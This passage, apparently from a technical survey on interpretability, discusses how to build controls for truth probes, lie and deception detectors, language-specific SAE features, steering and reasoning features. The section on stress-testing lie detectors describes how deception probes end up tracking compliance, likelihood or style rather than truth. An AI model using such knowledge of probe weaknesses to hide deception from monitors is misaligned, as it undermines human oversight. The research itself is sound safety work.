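The likelihood direction changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answers more than the direction fitted to number comparisons did. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because they tested all the directions on the Spanish words, where truth and likelihood nearly coincide. Negated statements would make a more informative test, because only a truth direction should reliably move the answers the right way.

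Wording can also mislead a truth probe. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on the words alone and compared them with the published probes. The word classifier trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than" had an accuracy of 0, presumably because the same two numbers have the opposite label. The 13-billion-parameter model's probe scored 0.07, so it probably relied on similar cues, while the 70-billion-parameter model's probe scored 0.55. After training on both kinds of comparison, both probes scored 0.97 on the Spanish words, compared with 0.49 for the word classifier. This rules out wording as the explanation for the 0.97, but not likelihood.

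### What recent truth and deception probes detect

In September 2026, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes for truth, lying or deception on three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They built datasets in which truth conflicts with another property:

- **Likelihood.** The prompt contains wrongly answered examples and a scoring rule that rewards false answers, which makes a false answer more likely than a true one.
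- **A persona's belief.** The model plays someone who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but the prompt doesn't tell it to express that belief.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting instruction, while the incorrect "[11]" follows it.

Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that many of these probes strongly track properties such as compliance or likelihood. They also trained a new linear probe on elementary facts, including answers that conflict with an instruction, and it passed all three.

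The likelihood test doesn't fully isolate likelihood, because the scoring rule also makes the false answer the one the prompt rewards. A probe that tracks compliance could therefore fail the test too. Prompts that make false answers likely without rewarding them, such as those about common misconceptions, would help separate likelihood from compliance.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about test design. If a model always gives the answer its prompt prescribes, a probe fitted to those examples can't distinguish truth from the prescribed answer, and testing it on more examples of the same kind won't reveal the problem. The test needs cases where the true answer differs from the prescribed one, just as Li and Kim used unlikely grammatical sentences and likely ungrammatical ones.

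Confidence seems to be a smaller problem for deception probes. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found only weak and inconsistent correlations between probe scores and the entropy of the model's predictions across 12 model-dataset combinations. But entropy doesn't measure how likely the actual response is. Probes trained on narrow data also appeared to rely on style, such as hedging and shorter answers. Shorter answers usually have a higher total log-likelihood, so likelihood could still affect the probe scores.

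### Why true statements are a poor control

Removing an error detector should not affect how a model handles well-formed sentences, but removing a truth feature may legitimately affect how it handles true statements. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) uses an artificial language to show why. Each example contains two statements that tend to be both true or both false, so a model that represents whether the first was true can predict the second better.

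Suppose 80% of examples are true, and each statement has one right ending and 100 equally likely wrong ones. After a true first statement, a model that tracks truth gives the second statement's right ending a probability of 1. After a false first statement, it gives each wrong ending 0.01. Without the truth feature, it uses the overall averages, 0.8 for the right ending and 0.002 for each wrong one. Removing the feature therefore lowers the log-probability of the second statement by 0.22 nats in true examples and 1.61 nats in false ones.

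A control that required true statements to stay the same would wrongly reject this feature. Text without a truth value is a better control, because a truth feature shouldn't affect the log-likelihood difference between likely and unlikely versions of that text. But most of the recent evidence comes from reading activations, and *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) lists the causal role of its truth directions as an open question.

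### Features for one language

Claims about language-specific features are easier to test because translations have nearly the same meaning. Deng, Wan and colleagues (*Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025) used parallel sentences in ten languages and sparse autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models and a Llama 3.1 model. They ranked features by their average activation in one language minus their average in the others. In most languages, the top feature scored much higher than the next.

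The researchers then ablated the top two features for each language except English and measured the loss, which is the average surprisal per token. Loss rose much more in the target language than in the others. This held for different target languages, so it is hard to explain as general damage, which should mostly affect the same languages whichever features they remove.

Deng and colleagues also made this a fairly demanding test by removing everything along the feature's direction, which can change the activations on Japanese text even if the SAE feature is inactive there. Setting an inactive SAE feature to zero does nothing, so under that method a French feature that is never active in Japanese would pass automatically. When they removed French features in the smaller Gemma model, Japanese loss stayed almost unchanged at every layer.

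The effects on French and Spanish were harder to separate. Removing French features raised Spanish loss substantially at some layers, though by less than French loss. At six layers, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two Spanish features. A score that compares one language with the average of nine others can miss this overlap, because a feature active in French and Spanish but inactive elsewhere still scores highly for both. Related languages are therefore a more useful control than distant ones.

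The features also respond to context. Putting Spanish text before a French or Korean noun made the Spanish features more active on the noun and the features for the noun's own language less active. This suggests that the features don't just recognise particular words, but it doesn't show exactly what they do. Removing a feature that helps the model predict French in general would raise loss on French but not on Japanese, and so would removing a feature that identifies the language as French. The control with other languages supports the claim that a feature is specific to French, but a claim about French grammar or vocabulary would need controls within French.

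Deng and colleagues also used the features to decide when to steer a model towards another language. They added a steering vector only at tokens where the original language's features were active. In 20 of 27 combinations of model and language, this both changed the output language more often and caused lower loss on other languages than steering at every token. Loss on other languages was lower in 25 of the 27. The comparison shows that this method is more selective, but not how loss on other languages compares with no steering.

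### Steering that breaks unrelated text

Steering a feature can have a broader effect than its name suggests. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied features that were more active when small chat models answered introspective questions, such as "what fascinates you?". They labelled three of these features in Qwen3-1.7B "philosophy of mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder".

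The researchers suppressed the features by adding a negative multiple of their directions at every token. The control prompts asked for a tomato soup recipe, an explanation of a car engine and instructions for changing a flat tyre. Suppressing one feature at a strength of 500 left the answers intact. Suppressing all three at that strength produced recipes with the right layout but meaningless content, including the ingredient "Tomato Vc. 100+", and an engine explanation that kept repeating "high-pressure".

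Adding three directions changes the activations more than adding one, so Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also compared interventions that disturbed the activations by similar amounts. The next table combines introspective and control prompts. "Flagged" is the share of outputs that a standard detector classified as broken, "placeholder" is the share with meaningless codes like the one above, and "diversity" is the variety of words relative to unsteered text.

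| Intervention in Qwen | Flagged | Placeholder | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three selected features | 4.2% | 9.7% | 0.56 |
| Philosophy feature alone, pushed harder | 4.4% | 1.1% | 0.65 |
| Random directions | 8.5% | 0.25% | 0.65 |
| Five other sets of three features | 8.3 to 54.2% | 0% | 0.30 to 1.17 |

All of these interventions can damage text in Qwen. Placeholder text was much more common with the three selected features, although that result is based on seven of 72 outputs. In a Llama model, the damage itself depended more on the direction. On the control prompts, the detector flagged 20.8% of outputs when three features were suppressed and none when random directions were used at a similar strength.

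Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the three Qwen features are jointly necessary for writing meaningful content. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because it suppresses the features by a fixed amount instead of ablating them. If a feature is inactive while the model writes a recipe, ablating it removes nothing, but adding a large negative multiple of its direction still changes the activations. The damage may come from that change rather than from losing information the recipe needed. Setting the three features to zero would be a better test of necessity.

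The standard detector also missed a lot of degraded text. It flags an output only if it has fewer than 20 characters, repeats a word at least six times in a row, or contains a run of at least 21 identical characters. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen amplified the three Qwen features, the detector flagged none of the answers to the control prompts. But diversity had fallen to 0.35, and every answer either repeated a five-word phrase or used too small a vocabulary to count as intact.

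Measuring likelihood didn't solve this problem. Amplifying one feature produced little more than separated, repeated words, yet the output's average surprisal under the unsteered model was only 1.3 times the baseline. Repetition is easy to predict, so broken text can have low surprisal and look fluent. One can avoid this by also using the steered model to score fixed, human-written answers to the same unrelated prompts.

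### Features for reasoning

Reasoning is harder still, because an answer may run to hundreds of tokens and has no natural partner that differs only in whether the model reasoned. Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, looked for SAE features that help models solve problems in English and could help them in languages with less training data. They call a set of features:

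- **sufficient** if activating it improves reasoning in the other language;
- **necessary** if suppressing it makes reasoning in English worse;
- **specific** if intervening on matched random features, or on features they excluded, doesn't have the same effect.

They started with problems that a model solved in English but not in the other language. They kept each feature that was the most active one at some point in the English answers but never in the other language's answers. They then discarded the most frequent half of these features, because very frequent features often reflect text generation in general. Steering with the most frequent features lowered accuracy in all three languages tested, which supports this choice. But frequency is only a rough guide, because a less frequent feature can still affect text that involves no reasoning.

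The table shows the percent accuracy of a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters on 311 mathematics problems. Each column is for the language used with English to select the features. The unsteered model scored 56.91% in English.

| Test | Thai | Korean | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other language, unsteered | 48.23 | 49.20 | 48.23 |
| Other language, selected features activated | 49.20 | 52.41 | 51.77 |
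| Other language, random features activated | 47.80 | 46.84 | 52.30 |
| English, selected features suppressed | 54.02 | 50.16 | 52.09 |
| English, random features suppressed | 55.16 | 55.09 | 55.52 |

The Korean results fit all three definitions. In Vietnamese, random features improved accuracy slightly more than the selected ones, so the result fails Song and colleagues' test of specificity. The Thai gain amounts to only about three problems, and suppressing the Thai set lowered English accuracy by just 1.1 points more than suppressing random features did. Song and colleagues' claim that the matched controls fail to reproduce either effect is too strong for these results.

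Their definition of specificity also covers less than "task-specific" does here. A comparison with random features can't show whether the selected features affect only reasoning, because features that improve a model's Korean in general could also raise its mathematics score. Checking this requires testing the selected features on a task without mathematical reasoning.

### Building a control for each target

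Of these materials, translations are the most similar to grammatical minimal pairs. For truth and reasoning, researchers usually have to balance several properties across a set of examples.

| Claimed target | Examples for selecting features | Control | Result that supports a specific effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | True and false statements matched for surprisal, including negations | Likely and unlikely text with no truth value | Judgments of truth change, but the likelihood gap in the control text doesn't |
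| One language | Translations of the same sentences | Closely related languages | Loss rises in the target language and stays nearly the same in the others |
| A concept used for steering | Prompts with and without the concept, matched for length and format | Unrelated prompts, with fixed answers and newly generated ones | Use of the concept changes, while other answers keep their likelihood, content and diversity |
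| Reasoning | Problems that need reasoning and versions that state the answer | Other tasks in the same language with similar initial accuracy | Accuracy falls on reasoning but not on the other tasks |

For reasoning, one version of a problem might say that Ann has three apples and buys four more, then ask how many she has. The other could add "so she has seven" before the question. Features that represent the numbers or the story should be active in both versions, so the pair is useful for selecting features specific to reasoning. But it is a weak control for ablation. Copying "seven" is much easier than calculating it, so general damage could reduce accuracy only on the harder version. Questions about obscure facts are a better control if the intact model answers them about as accurately as the reasoning problems.
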